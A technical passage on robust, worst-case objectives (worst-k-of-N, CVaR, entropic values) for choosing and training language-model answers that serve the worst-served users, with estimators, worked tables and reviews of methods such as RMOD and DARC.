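Other weightings are possible. *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses one parameter to set the weights over environments, from the plain average at 0 to approximately the worst 10% at 21. The entropic objective bases a user's weight on the score rather than its rank.

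### Averaging before or after taking the lowest score

With more than one prompt, a developer has to decide whether to average over prompts before or after finding the lowest score. One option is to average each user's scores over all prompts and take the lowest average. The other is to take the lowest score on each prompt and average those. In this invented example, three models answer two prompts for a nurse and a schoolchild:

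| Model | Nurse's scores | Schoolchild's scores | Lowest average | Average of lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9, 3 | 3, 9 | **6** | 3 |
| Q | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5 | **5** |
| R | 8, 8 | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |

The lowest of the users' average scores is always at least as high as the average of each prompt's lowest score. On each prompt, the lowest score is no higher than any given user's score, so the average of the lowest scores can't exceed any user's average. The same inequality holds when both quantities use the mean of the k lowest values instead of the single lowest.

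Maximising the lowest average addresses the complaint that an assistant keeps serving the same user badly, which the schoolchild could make about model R. Maximising the average of the lowest scores addresses the complaint that a particular reply was useless, which both users could make about model P. The second objective ranks R above P, even though the schoolchild always gets the lower score from R, because it ignores whether the lowest score goes to the same user each time. Rawls's argument concerns lasting disadvantage, so it fits the lowest average better.

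Reinforcement learning with several objectives involves a choice similar to the one between ex-ante and ex-post welfare in the coin-flip example. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends averaging outcomes before evaluating them when the same user returns many times, and evaluating each outcome before averaging when each run serves a different person. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) gives similar advice.

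Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) evaluated each outcome first in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. When an outcome covers a series of decisions, a fair system then needs a memory. In their example, an assistant that buys dessert for a household should consider who got their favourite last week. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes another option, evaluating every step separately. This makes sense when one bad moment matters in itself, such as a dangerous instruction in an otherwise helpful conversation.

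A developer who wants to raise the lowest score on each prompt can pick each answer separately, but raising the lowest average requires keeping track of which users scored low on earlier prompts. The developer therefore needs a way to recognise the same user, or the same kind of user, from one prompt to the next.

### What happens when the reward itself is uncertain?

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) used k-of-N to make a system careful in unfamiliar situations. Its N samples were guesses about one unknown reward function. In a population of users, however, different scores can all be correct because people want different things. A panel of simulated users combines the two cases, since a low score may reflect a real need or a mistake by the simulating model.

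In the first task, the system received images of handwritten digits and had eleven actions to choose from. Naming the right digit earned 1 point and naming a wrong one earned nothing. The eleventh action, which the researchers describe as asking for help, always earned 0.25. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict these rewards, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. The networks made similar predictions for digits, but their predictions could differ for images unlike any in their training data. The researchers then presented 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 of letters, to which no digit label applies.

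A system that trusted a single network asked for help on under 2% of the clothing images. The results for 1-of-20, the most cautious setting, depended heavily on the order of averaging:

| How the worst of 20 networks was chosen | Help on clothing | Help on letters |
|---|---|---|
| By average reward over all images | 29% | 6% |
| Separately for each image | 89% | 68% |

A network that predicts a low reward for one image may predict a high reward for the next, so choosing the worst network for each image reveals disagreement that is mostly lost when predictions are averaged over thousands of images. When the worst network was chosen for each image, most of the letters on which the system didn't ask for help resembled digits, such as o and s.

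This caution made little difference on familiar images. All the policies labelled between 96% and 99% of new digits correctly, and 1-of-20 asked for help on at most 2% of them. It made more difference in a harder version of the task, where the rewards and penalties varied by digit and help was only sometimes available. When the researchers chose the worst network separately for each image and help was available, 1-of-20 labelled 84.1% of digits correctly and asked for help on 10.4%. The average-case setting, 10-of-10, labelled 99.3% correctly.

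In this version, asking for help when none was available carried a large penalty. The cautious policies never did this, and switched to the labels with the smallest penalties for a mistake. No one had specified which actions were safe, so the system must have inferred this from the networks' predictions.

Lowering k no longer made the system more cautious on unfamiliar images when the researchers added some noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digit images. The networks hadn't seen enough examples to learn that asking for help reliably earns reward. With 10% of the images, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set. A worst-case objective therefore depends on what its samples have learned, so if no simulated user on a panel recognises that an answer is unsafe or confusing for a certain kind of person, choosing a smaller k won't protect that person.

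A driving simulation tested decisions with longer-term effects. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and the system lost points for hitting them. Obstacles then appeared on the road itself. Policies that maximised the average almost always drove at full speed. Policies with a smaller k drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road.

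All of these systems stored their policies as tables and evaluated every sampled reward function exactly in each round, which isn't feasible for a language model. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) later adapted the approach to a simulated plant-watering robot that uses neural networks and can't always observe its reward. The paper reports that the robot learned to act cautiously where its reward predictions were unreliable.

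## How is it estimated from a limited number of noisy simulated users?

A developer can't collect scores from everyone in a population, so they must estimate the worst-k-of-N value from a panel of M simulated users. If M is at least N, the developer can take every group of N panel members, average the k lowest scores within each group, and average the results over the groups. With M = 5 and N = 3, there are ten groups.

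The developer doesn't need to list the groups, because a user's influence depends only on their rank. Sort the M scores from lowest to highest. The user in place i is the j-th lowest in a group when the group contains j − 1 of the i − 1 users below them and N − j of the M − i users above them. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, there are C(i − 1, j − 1) × C(M − i, N − j) such groups. The user's score counts when j is at most k, and then makes up 1/k of the group's result. The weight on the i-th lowest score is therefore:

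weight(i) = (1/k) × Σ C(i − 1, j − 1) × C(M − i, N − j) / C(M, N), summed over j from 1 to k

For 1-of-3 with a panel of five, the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. For 2-of-3 they are 0.3, 0.3, 0.25, 0.15 and 0. The invented five-user table then gives:

| Answer | Scores, lowest first | 1-of-3 estimate | 2-of-3 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
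| C | 5, 8, 8, 8, 8 | **6.2** | **7.1** |
| D | 3, 7, 7, 7, 10 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

C wins under 1-of-3 although B has the higher minimum, because four of the ten groups leave out user 5, and C's lowest score in those groups is 8.

If the panel is a random sample of the population, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many panels. Each group of N panel members is a random draw of N users, so its expected result is the true value, and averaging over groups doesn't change that. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, use this argument for the highest score among k attempts at a problem. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains models to simplify mathematical proofs, notes that reversing the signs of the scores gives the formula for the lowest score.

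Treating the panel as the whole population gives C a 1-of-3 value of 6.54 and A a value of 5.58. These figures would be right if each user stood for exactly a fifth of the population, but if the five are only a sample, they are too high on average because a draw can include the same user twice and so cover fewer than three different people.

Walder and Karkhanis prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the expected lowest score among N users from a panel of fewer than N. If each user independently gives a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, the expected lowest score is p^N. The expected value of any formula that uses M scores is a polynomial in p of degree at most M, so it can't equal p^N for every p if M is below N.

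With M = N there is only one group, and the estimate is the mean of the panel's k lowest scores. A bigger panel makes the estimate steadier by spreading the weight over more users. With 20 users and a 2-of-8 objective, the five lowest scores carry 82% of the weight and the six highest carry none.

### Small panels make the tail look better than it is

Estimating CVaR at 25% by averaging the lowest quarter of the panel's scores overstates, on average, how well the worst-served quarter of the population fares. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves the equivalent result for losses, where lower is better and estimates from a small batch understate the worst case on average.

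The size of the error follows from the link between CVaR and k-of-N. With eight users, for example, the expected estimate is the 2-of-8 value, so the earlier comparison for evenly spread scores also gives the error here. The error is 0.075 with four users, 0.042 with eight and 0.005 with 80, shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/M.

Levy and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the distribution of scores, the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of sampled users, and that it does shrink this slowly for all-or-nothing scores. If a quarter of users give an answer 0 and the rest give it 1, the true CVaR at 25% is 0, but the expected estimate is 0.32 with four sampled users, 0.23 with eight and about 0.08 with 80.

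In experiments with image classifiers, Levy and colleagues found the error negligible even with batches of about 10. They also tried a correction that occasionally draws a much larger batch, which removed most of the bias but made the gradient estimates so variable that the simple method worked better. A panel of 10 may be less adequate for answers that a user either can or can't use, such as instructions in a language that some users don't read. A developer can also avoid the problem by adopting 2-of-8 as the objective, since its group-averaging estimate is unbiased.

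### Noise punishes answers that serve everyone equally

So far each score has been exact, but a simulated user may give the same answer a 5 on one call and a 7 on the next. Suppose every score in the table has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. These errors tend to cancel in an average but not in a minimum, because the minimum tends to select the users with the most negative errors.

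B's true minimum is 6 and C's is 5. With the noise, the expected observed minimum is about 4.84 for B and 4.97 for C, so the order reverses. B's minimum falls further because any of its five users can get an unusually low score, whereas user 5 nearly always has the lowest score for C. The drop is larger with more users. If every user's true score is 6, the expected observed minimum is 4.84 with five users, 4.13 with 20 and 3.49 with 100. Noise pushes the estimate down while a small panel pushes the CVaR estimate up, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

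The most direct remedy is to score each answer several times and average each user's scores before taking the minimum. Here, two scores per user are enough to put B back above C, with expected minimums of about 5.18 and 5.00. But averaging only reduces errors that vary from call to call. If the simulating model consistently gets a persona's needs wrong, every score contains the same error.

Averaging more scores per candidate doesn't always improve the choice. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) gives an example with two candidates worth 0 and 0.5, where each score is off by exactly 1 in either direction. Choosing by one score per candidate yields an expected value of 0.375, while choosing by the mean of two yields 0.344. This happens because the noise has only two possible values, so the example is weak evidence against repeated scoring in general.

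Shrinkage needs no extra scores if the developer already knows how large the noise is. It moves each score towards the answer's mean, by a fraction of the distance equal to the share of the variance that is noise. B's scores differ only because of noise, so shrinkage ideally moves them all back to about 6. For C, the variance between users is about 1.8 and the noise adds 1, so shrinkage moves an observed 5 from user 5 to about 5.9. B's minimum is still slightly higher, but C now appears to serve user 5 better than it really does. Shrinkage works well when users' true scores follow a bell curve, but badly for a single user with genuinely unusual needs, whom a worst-case objective is supposed to find.

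A larger k averages out some of the noise. The mean of the two lowest observed scores is about 5.17 for B and 5.98 for C, against true values of 6 and 6.5, so both are too low but in the right order. The cost is that the developer is now optimising a more lenient objective. (DARC, a selection method described below, uses lower confidence bounds instead.)

### A judge can correlate well overall and still choose badly

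Developers often validate a judge, a model that scores answers, by checking how well its scores correlate with reference scores across a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this check can mislead. GPT-5 rated four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 without playing any particular user.

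The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer the judge scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Most of the variance was between prompts (74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores). Much of the overall correlation could therefore come from the judge giving higher scores on prompts that tend to get good answers, which does not help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

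The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, which produced ties in 67% of comparisons between two answers to a prompt. Landesberg then compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
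| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.2 lost far less than the others, so current judges may well do better. But the gap between the two correlations appeared for every judge.

Asking judges to compare answers directly had mixed results. On 7,000 pairs of answers, having GPT-5 choose between the two raised its share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when judges compared all four answers to a prompt pair by pair, they did worse than when they scored each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini's share fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% in a pilot with 40 prompts.

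Scoring each answer five times raised accuracy slightly, from 48.4% to 51.4%, and reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. Landesberg also simulated a rule that scored every answer once and then rescored only the top two when they were close. This achieved most of the same gain, reaching 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20.

The simulated users in a panel must rank the answers to a prompt correctly, as a single judge must, but their scores for each answer must also show which user it serves worst. When Landesberg recalibrated the judges' scores without changing their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23% but the quality of the choices barely changed. But with several users, recalibration can change which answer wins, as in the earlier example of a harsh marker.

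### Check the winner with fresh users

Selecting the best of J candidates adds another error, because the winner is likely to be an answer whose scores were too high by chance. For normally distributed values and errors, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement of the winner's quality as the product of the share of the variance that is noise, the standard deviation of the measured values, and the expected maximum of J standard normal draws. For 16 candidates, that maximum is about 1.77. If half the variance is noise and the standard deviation is one point, the winner's score is about 0.9 points too high on average. Any error common to all the candidates is added to this.

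The same problem affects a rule that accepts a change to a model whenever the measured effect is positive. Suppose a change really lowers the score by one point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The rule accepts the change about 16% of the time, and the average measured gain in those cases is about half a point.

Shah and Li study how to evaluate the winner without this bias. Suppose each candidate has three scores. The developer picks a winner with two of them and evaluates it with the third, repeats this until each score has been held back once, and averages the three evaluations. This average is unbiased for a procedure that selects with two scores, but not for one that selects with all three. Shah and Li prove that no formula using only the existing scores is unbiased when all three are used for selection, but one new score for the winner gives an unbiased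 estimate.

When only one score is held back, avoiding bias can make the estimate less accurate. With normally distributed noise, collecting 16 times as many scores cuts the worst-case squared error of the best unbiased method to about a quarter, while a method that allows some bias can cut it to about a sixteenth. In simulations with 16 scores per candidate, reusing the scores was more accurate in several cases, including when two candidates tied for best.

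Held-back scores also need to be independent of the ones used for selection. In a simulation with true values between 0 and 1, Shah and Li found that a correlation of 0.4 between repeated scores led the held-back scores to overstate the winner's true value by 0.18. Repeated calls to the same model with the same persona probably have correlated errors, so new personas are better for the final check than new calls to the old ones. But new personas don't remove mistakes that the simulating model makes about everyone.

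One fresh user's score is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average, but the polynomial argument above implies that an unbiased estimate of the worst-k-of-N value needs at least N fresh users. Fresh users correct only the error from selection. Their scores are noisy too, so their observed minimum will still tend to be too low.

### From estimates to gradients

To train a model, a developer also needs the gradient, which gives the direction for adjusting the model's weights. If the whole panel scores each answer, GRPO can simply use the panel's estimate as that answer's score.

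The gradient is different when each simulated user has their own conversation with the model and the objective is the mean of the k lowest scores among N conversations. Let R_i be the score of conversation i, and let g_i be the gradient of the log-probability of what the model wrote in it, which is the direction that makes those words more likely. Write f for the mean of the k lowest scores. The derivation has three steps:

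1. The gradient of the expected value of f is the expected value of f × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N). Bagirov and colleagues derive this for any function f that combines several scores into one.
2. Each g_i averages to zero over the model's possible responses. In the term for conversation i, the developer can therefore subtract any number that doesn't depend on conversation i. A good choice is the mean of the k lowest scores among the other N − 1 conversations.
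3. If conversation i isn't among the k lowest, leaving it out changes nothing, so its term is zero. If it is, leaving it out lets in the next-lowest score, S₍k+1₎, and the difference is (R_i − S₍k+1₎)/k.

The gradient is therefore the expected value of a sum over the k lowest conversations only:

Σ (R_i − S₍k+1₎)/k × g_i

If eight conversations have scores of 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and k = 2, the first gets a weight of (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5, the second gets −0.5, and the other six get 0.

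*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the drawbacks of the standard CVaR gradient, which has almost the same form. It discards most of the data and never reinforces a success. Every weight is negative or zero, so the model learns which responses to avoid but gets no direct information about what to do instead. If the lowest scores are all equal, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. That could easily happen when simulated users give whole-number scores, since three 2s at the bottom of the example would be enough.

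Drawing more than N conversations and averaging over groups, as in the estimator above, uses more of the data. With eight conversations, the five lowest-scoring conversations can all receive some weight under a 1-of-4 objective, compared with only two under a 2-of-8 objective.

### What training for the best sample shows

The same derivation applies to training for the highest of k scores (max@k), but it gives positive weights to the best samples instead of negative weights to the worst. Walder and Karkhanis used this method to train Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from 2024, on mathematics problems. Compared with ordinary training, optimising for the best of eight attempts raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 42.6% to 48.4%, but lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 22.2% to 20.7%.

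But an unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee good training. Bagirov and colleagues tested several versions on the CodeContests problems, measuring the expected best score among 128 programs. The untrained model scored 0.710. Walder and Karkhanis's version, which subtracts a baseline computed from the other samples, scored 0.647. Replacing that baseline with GRPO's usual standardisation raised the score to 0.693.

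The best version reached 0.718 by also correcting for stale samples. Training usually makes several updates from one batch, so after the first update the samples come from a slightly older version of the model. An exact correction must account for how the probability of every sample in every group has changed, which takes too much computation. Bagirov and colleagues used an approximation that is accurate when those changes are small. A worst-k-of-N objective over separate conversations would need a similar correction, and it would lack the positive examples that max@k provides.

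### Using more of the samples

Luo and Delage address the wasted data by computing the same objective in a second way. A neural network can learn from every sampled run, including the successful ones, to predict the quantiles that CVaR averages. Their method combines the usual CVaR gradient with one based on these predictions.

Luo and Delage tested their combined method on three simulated control tasks, each with a risky option and a safe one, and updated the policy after every 20 runs. In a maze where the shortest path crossed a square with a highly variable reward, the objective was CVaR at 10%, so only about two runs in each batch contributed to the standard gradient. The standard method failed to learn a sensible route, while the combined method quickly settled on the longer, safer path. In a landing task, only the combined method learned to land almost always on the safe side. They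 don't prove that the combined method converges to the best policy. The method also relies on tracking rewards from step to step, so it seems better suited to long conversations than to single answers with one score each.

Another approach replaces the sharp cutoff with weights that decline gradually from the worst run to the best. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) sorts the runs in each batch by total reward and uses each run's rank to set its weight in the gradient. It compares each reward with the predicted reward, so a run that goes better than predicted can still reinforce the actions that led to it. In six robot navigation tasks, moderately pessimistic weights reduced collisions and other adverse events while raising total reward. Training took 13% longer than with a standard method, partly because of the sorting.

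## How can a model pick the answer that serves the worst-served users?

The simplest method is best-of-J sampling with a worst-case score, where the system samples J answers and returns the one with the highest worst-k-of-N estimate across the panel. The system can only choose among the sampled answers, so if all J use the same technical vocabulary, it can't return one that suits a schoolchild. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) addresses this by prompting the model for answers that vary along chosen moral dimensions, then holding a vote among reward models that each represent one person. It mainly uses instant-runoff voting, because language models tend to write clusters of similar answers, which can split the support of like-minded voters under other voting rules. Scoring each answer by its mean or minimum across users also avoids vote splitting, because an answer's score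 doesn't depend on the other candidates.

In some published methods, the users are real people. In some they are language models that imitate people, and in several they are quality criteria such as harmlessness.

### Consensus statements for real people

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used an early version of the procedure to try to help small groups agree on political questions. They recruited people in the UK, mostly in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, took the opinions as input and generated 16 candidate statements that the group might accept.

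A reward model then predicted how strongly each person would agree with each statement, given what that person had written. The researchers combined these predictions using the family of rules described earlier, which runs from the mean to the minimum as aversion to inequality grows. The participants then rated the chosen statements on a seven-point scale.

Selecting by the minimum or the product of the predictions, rather than the mean, made no reliable difference to average agreement or to agreement from the strongest dissenter. Bakker and colleagues point out that selecting by the mean already raised the lowest rating in the group compared with their baselines. In 40.8% of cases where group members had started on different sides of a question, everyone agreed at least somewhat with the statement selected by the mean.

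The rules also had little opportunity to pick different statements, because on about half of the questions everyone in the group was on the same side from the start. Selection itself had a small effect. In a regression on the participants' ratings, choosing from 16 statements instead of returning a single one had a coefficient of 0.12, compared with 0.40 for using the fine-tuned model instead of one prompted with examples. If selection matters this little, a difference between two selection rules will be hard to detect. The null result is therefore weak evidence about users with very different needs.

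Leaving people out had a clearer effect. When the researchers silently omitted some people's opinions, those people's agreement was 0.47 points lower than that of people whose opinions the model had read. A user whose needs nobody on the panel represents could likewise get a worse answer, whichever rule combines the scores.

### Quality criteria in place of users

*Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2024 workshop paper, takes the minimum over criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Each criterion has its own reward model, and the system returns the candidate whose lowest score is highest.

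Users weigh these criteria differently, and a developer rarely knows the weights. Suppose an answer scores 8 for helpfulness, 7 for harmlessness and 3 for conciseness. A user who weighs them equally values it at 6, and one who cares only about conciseness values it at 3. No set of weights gives less than 3, so raising the lowest criterion score raises the lowest value any user could place on the answer.

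This guarantee covers some users who probably don't exist, such as a person who wants a short answer and doesn't care whether it helps. It doesn't cover needs that the criteria don't measure, so an answer could score well on all three and still be useless to someone who can't understand its vocabulary.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea while the model is still writing. Its method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), builds the answer in blocks of text. At each step, the model writes several possible next blocks. For each criterion, a model trained to predict the final score from an unfinished answer (a value function) rates every block. The algorithm then searches for the least favourable weights on the criteria, adds the block with the highest weighted rating, and repeats.

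The weights come from a game between the model and an opponent:

max over π, min over w: λ Σ w_g V_g(π) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model's probability of writing each block, w_g is the weight on criterion g, and V_g is the predicted final score on that criterion. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far π is from the original model π_ref, and λ sets how much the scores matter relative to that distance.

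The order of "max" and "min" doesn't affect the solution, because the expression is linear in w and concave in π. For fixed weights, the best π multiplies the original probability of each block by e^(λ × weighted rating) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting this back leaves a problem in the weights alone:

minimise over w: log E[e^(λ Σ w_g V_g(z))]

The average is over blocks z from the original model. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is the best solution overall, and it has only one unknown per criterion. The algorithm starts with equal weights and adjusts them in small steps. The blocks' ratings don't depend on the weights, so the algorithm calculates them only once per step.

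With whole answers in place of blocks and users in place of criteria, RMOD selects B from the five-user table. No user scores any answer lower than user 5 does, so the opponent puts all the weight on user 5.

However, RMOD does not always pick the answer with the highest minimum score. In the earlier coin-flip example, the three answers have scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). By symmetry the opponent weighs the two users equally, so the weighted scores are 5, 5 and 4. RMOD therefore returns one of the first two answers and leaves one user with a 0, although the third would give both a 4. This happens because the game allows the model to randomise and counts expected scores, but the algorithm then picks a single answer. Short blocks should reduce the problem, because after a one-sided block the value functions predict a low score for the neglected criterion and the weights shift towards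 it.

Son and colleagues tested RMOD on several alignment datasets with up to ten criteria. It achieved higher worst-case rewards than the baselines and won more comparisons, whether reward models or a language model scored the answers. These gains are on the lowest-scoring criterion, so they don't show that any group of people received better answers.

Treating criteria as players in a game doesn't necessarily protect the weakest one. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats each criterion as a player that offers the model an incentive to write text that scores well on it, up to a limit that depends on a weight chosen by the user. A criterion with a low weight therefore has little influence, even if the answer does badly on it. This suits cases where the user is known, whereas RMOD is meant for cases where the user is unknown.

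### How does DARC weight dissatisfied users?

DARC, short for Disagreement-Aware Alignment via Risk-Constrained Decoding, works with the whole distribution of people's scores for each answer. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, replace the mean with an entropic value:

V = −(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−β × score))

The term e^(−β × score) grows quickly as a score falls, so low scores carry the most weight in the average. Taking the logarithm of that average and dividing by −β gives the entropic value, which is on the same scale as the original scores. This value approaches the mean score as β approaches 0 and the minimum score as β grows.

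For answer A in the five-user table, with β = 1, the average of e^(−score) is (4e^−9 + e^−2)/5, or about 0.0272. The entropic value is −ln(0.0272), which is about 3.61. The other answers at the same setting are:

| Answer | Mean | Entropic value | Risk premium | User 5's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **7.6** | 3.61 | 3.99 | 99.6% |
| B | 6.0 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 20% |
| C | 7.4 | **6.43** | 0.97 | 83% |
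| D | 6.8 | 4.56 | 2.24 | 95% |

C wins here. A wins if β is below about 0.06, and B wins if it is above about 1.57.

The last column comes from a theorem that Zou and colleagues use to interpret the entropic value as a worst case:

V = min over Q of { average score under Q + (1/β) × KL(Q ‖ P) }

P is the actual mix of users and Q is any other mix of the same users. An opponent can shift the mix towards dissatisfied users, but pays a price that rises with the distance from P. The opponent's best choice gives each user a weight proportional to e^(−β × score). For answer C, this raises user 5's share from 20% to 83%. The average score in the new mix is 5.50, and the price is 0.93, which add up to 6.43. (CVaR instead lets the opponent raise any user's weight for free, up to a fixed limit.)

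This penalty makes the entropic value less sensitive than the minimum to a single odd persona. If one user in 1,000 scores an answer 0 and the rest score it 9, the minimum is 0 but the entropic value at β = 1 is about 6.8.

Adding two points to every score adds two points to every entropic value and leaves the ranking unchanged, but multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying β by ten. A developer who moves from a 10-point to a 100-point scale without adjusting β would therefore rank answers by something close to their minimum score.

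### Limiting disagreement directly

An answer's risk premium is its mean score minus its entropic value. It is 0 when everyone gives the same score, and it grows as the scores spread out. DARC can cap the risk premium, excluding any candidate above a chosen limit. In the table, a cap of 1 excludes A and D, and a cap of 0.5 leaves only B. DARC drops the cap if no candidate meets it. DARC can also apply a penalty by subtracting a multiple of the risk premium from the entropic value. B overtakes C once that multiple exceeds about 0.44.

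A low risk premium doesn't mean an answer is good, because an answer that everyone rates 1 also has a premium of 0. That is why both versions still maximise the entropic value. A third version, DARC-ε, finds the candidates whose entropic value is within ε of the best and returns the one whose scores have the smallest standard deviation. With ε = 0.5 it would choose B over C.

Zou and colleagues give a second, statistical reason to avoid answers that divide people: their averages are harder to estimate. With n ratings per candidate, the paper derives a lower confidence bound on each true mean:

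m − c × s × √(ln(J/δ)/n) − c × (b − a) × ln(J/δ)/n

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings, the scale runs from a to b, and c is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, all J true means are above their bounds. The last term is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest bound is the one with the highest mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

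This bound is meant to avoid overestimating the average, not to protect the worst-served users. The multiple shrinks as the number of ratings grows. If it is 0.5 with five raters, C wins. With 100 raters divided in the same proportions, it falls to about 0.11 and A wins, even though 20 people now give A a 2. A developer who wants to protect those 20 people needs the entropic value or a worst-k-of-N objective, because neither returns to the mean as the panel grows.

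### What did DARC change?

The strongest test used several human ratings of answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts. One set of raters supplied the scores for selection and a different set evaluated the winners. Disagreement is the standard deviation between raters:

| Selection rule | Mean rating | Disagreement | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All prompts** | | | |
| Best-of-J by mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
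| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC with a cap | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| **Fifth of prompts with most disagreement** | | | |
| Best-of-J by mean | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC with a cap | 8.11 | 0.65 | 7.35 |
| DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The rise in the mean is surprising because the baseline selects for the mean, while DARC gives some of it up. It probably happened because the averages used for selection were noisy, so best-of-J often picked answers that a few raters had overrated. If so, part of DARC's gain comes from better estimates of the average and might shrink with more raters.

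The last column is CVaR at 10%, calculated over prompts instead of users. It shows that DARC produced fewer poor results overall, but not whether the same person kept getting them, because the raters aren't grouped or followed from one prompt to the next.

The paper also reports the mean minus twice the disagreement. On the most disputed prompts, its figures for DARC and DARC-ε are 0.3 higher than this formula gives. The recalculated values, 6.70 and 7.04 respectively, are still well above the 5.62 for best-of-J.

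Most of the other tests involved no users. Zou and colleagues made small changes to the style of each answer, scored every version with a reward model, and used the spread of the scores as a proxy for human disagreement. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench, DARC-ε reduced this spread from 6.50 to 5.29, while the average reward fell only from 4.53 to 4.46. But DARC-ε selects answers partly for their small spread, so the reduction is expected.

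The reward model's sensitivity to wording had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement between human raters, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and answer length. It also identified 64% of the prompts in the top fifth for human disagreement. This measure could help a developer decide which prompts need a full panel, but it can't show which users an answer fails.

One version of DARC comes closer to a panel by using three reward models to score every candidate. It applies the entropic formula a second time, across the models, to give more weight to the least favourable score. DARC-ε won 296 comparisons against best-of-J, tied 168 and lost 36. However, the same three reward models both chose and judged the answers, so the result may partly reflect their shared errors.

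*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) targets those errors. The method trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model can judge reliably, so the method lowers its score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-J with Llama 3.2 3B peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512.

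Simulated users could misjudge unusual answers in the same way, and a worst-case objective helps only if at least one of them notices the problem.

### Has anyone tried this with personas?

No published study appears to have applied a worst-k-of-N objective directly to simulated users with personas, either to choose answers or to train a model. The closest test is in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025). Its simulated users are copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each prompted with one real person's written opinion on a political issue, which contains much less information about that person than a full persona would.

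The method measures how likely each simulated user would be to write the statement, rather than asking users for ratings. It expresses this as a perplexity, which is lower when the wording is more predictable for that user. A statement's score is its highest perplexity across users, so the score depends on the least satisfied user, and lower is better.

Blair and Larson compared two ways of searching for a good statement word by word with three ways of producing whole statements. Beam search extends several partial statements at once and keeps the four with the best worst-case score at each step. Lookahead search examines short continuations before choosing each word. The average results over three political issues were:

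| Method | Highest perplexity across users |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Lookahead search | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, using Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The Habermas Machine drafts group statements, collects critiques and holds a vote. Its original statements scored poorly, probably in part because they came from a different model and the test gives higher scores to wording that Llama is more likely to produce.

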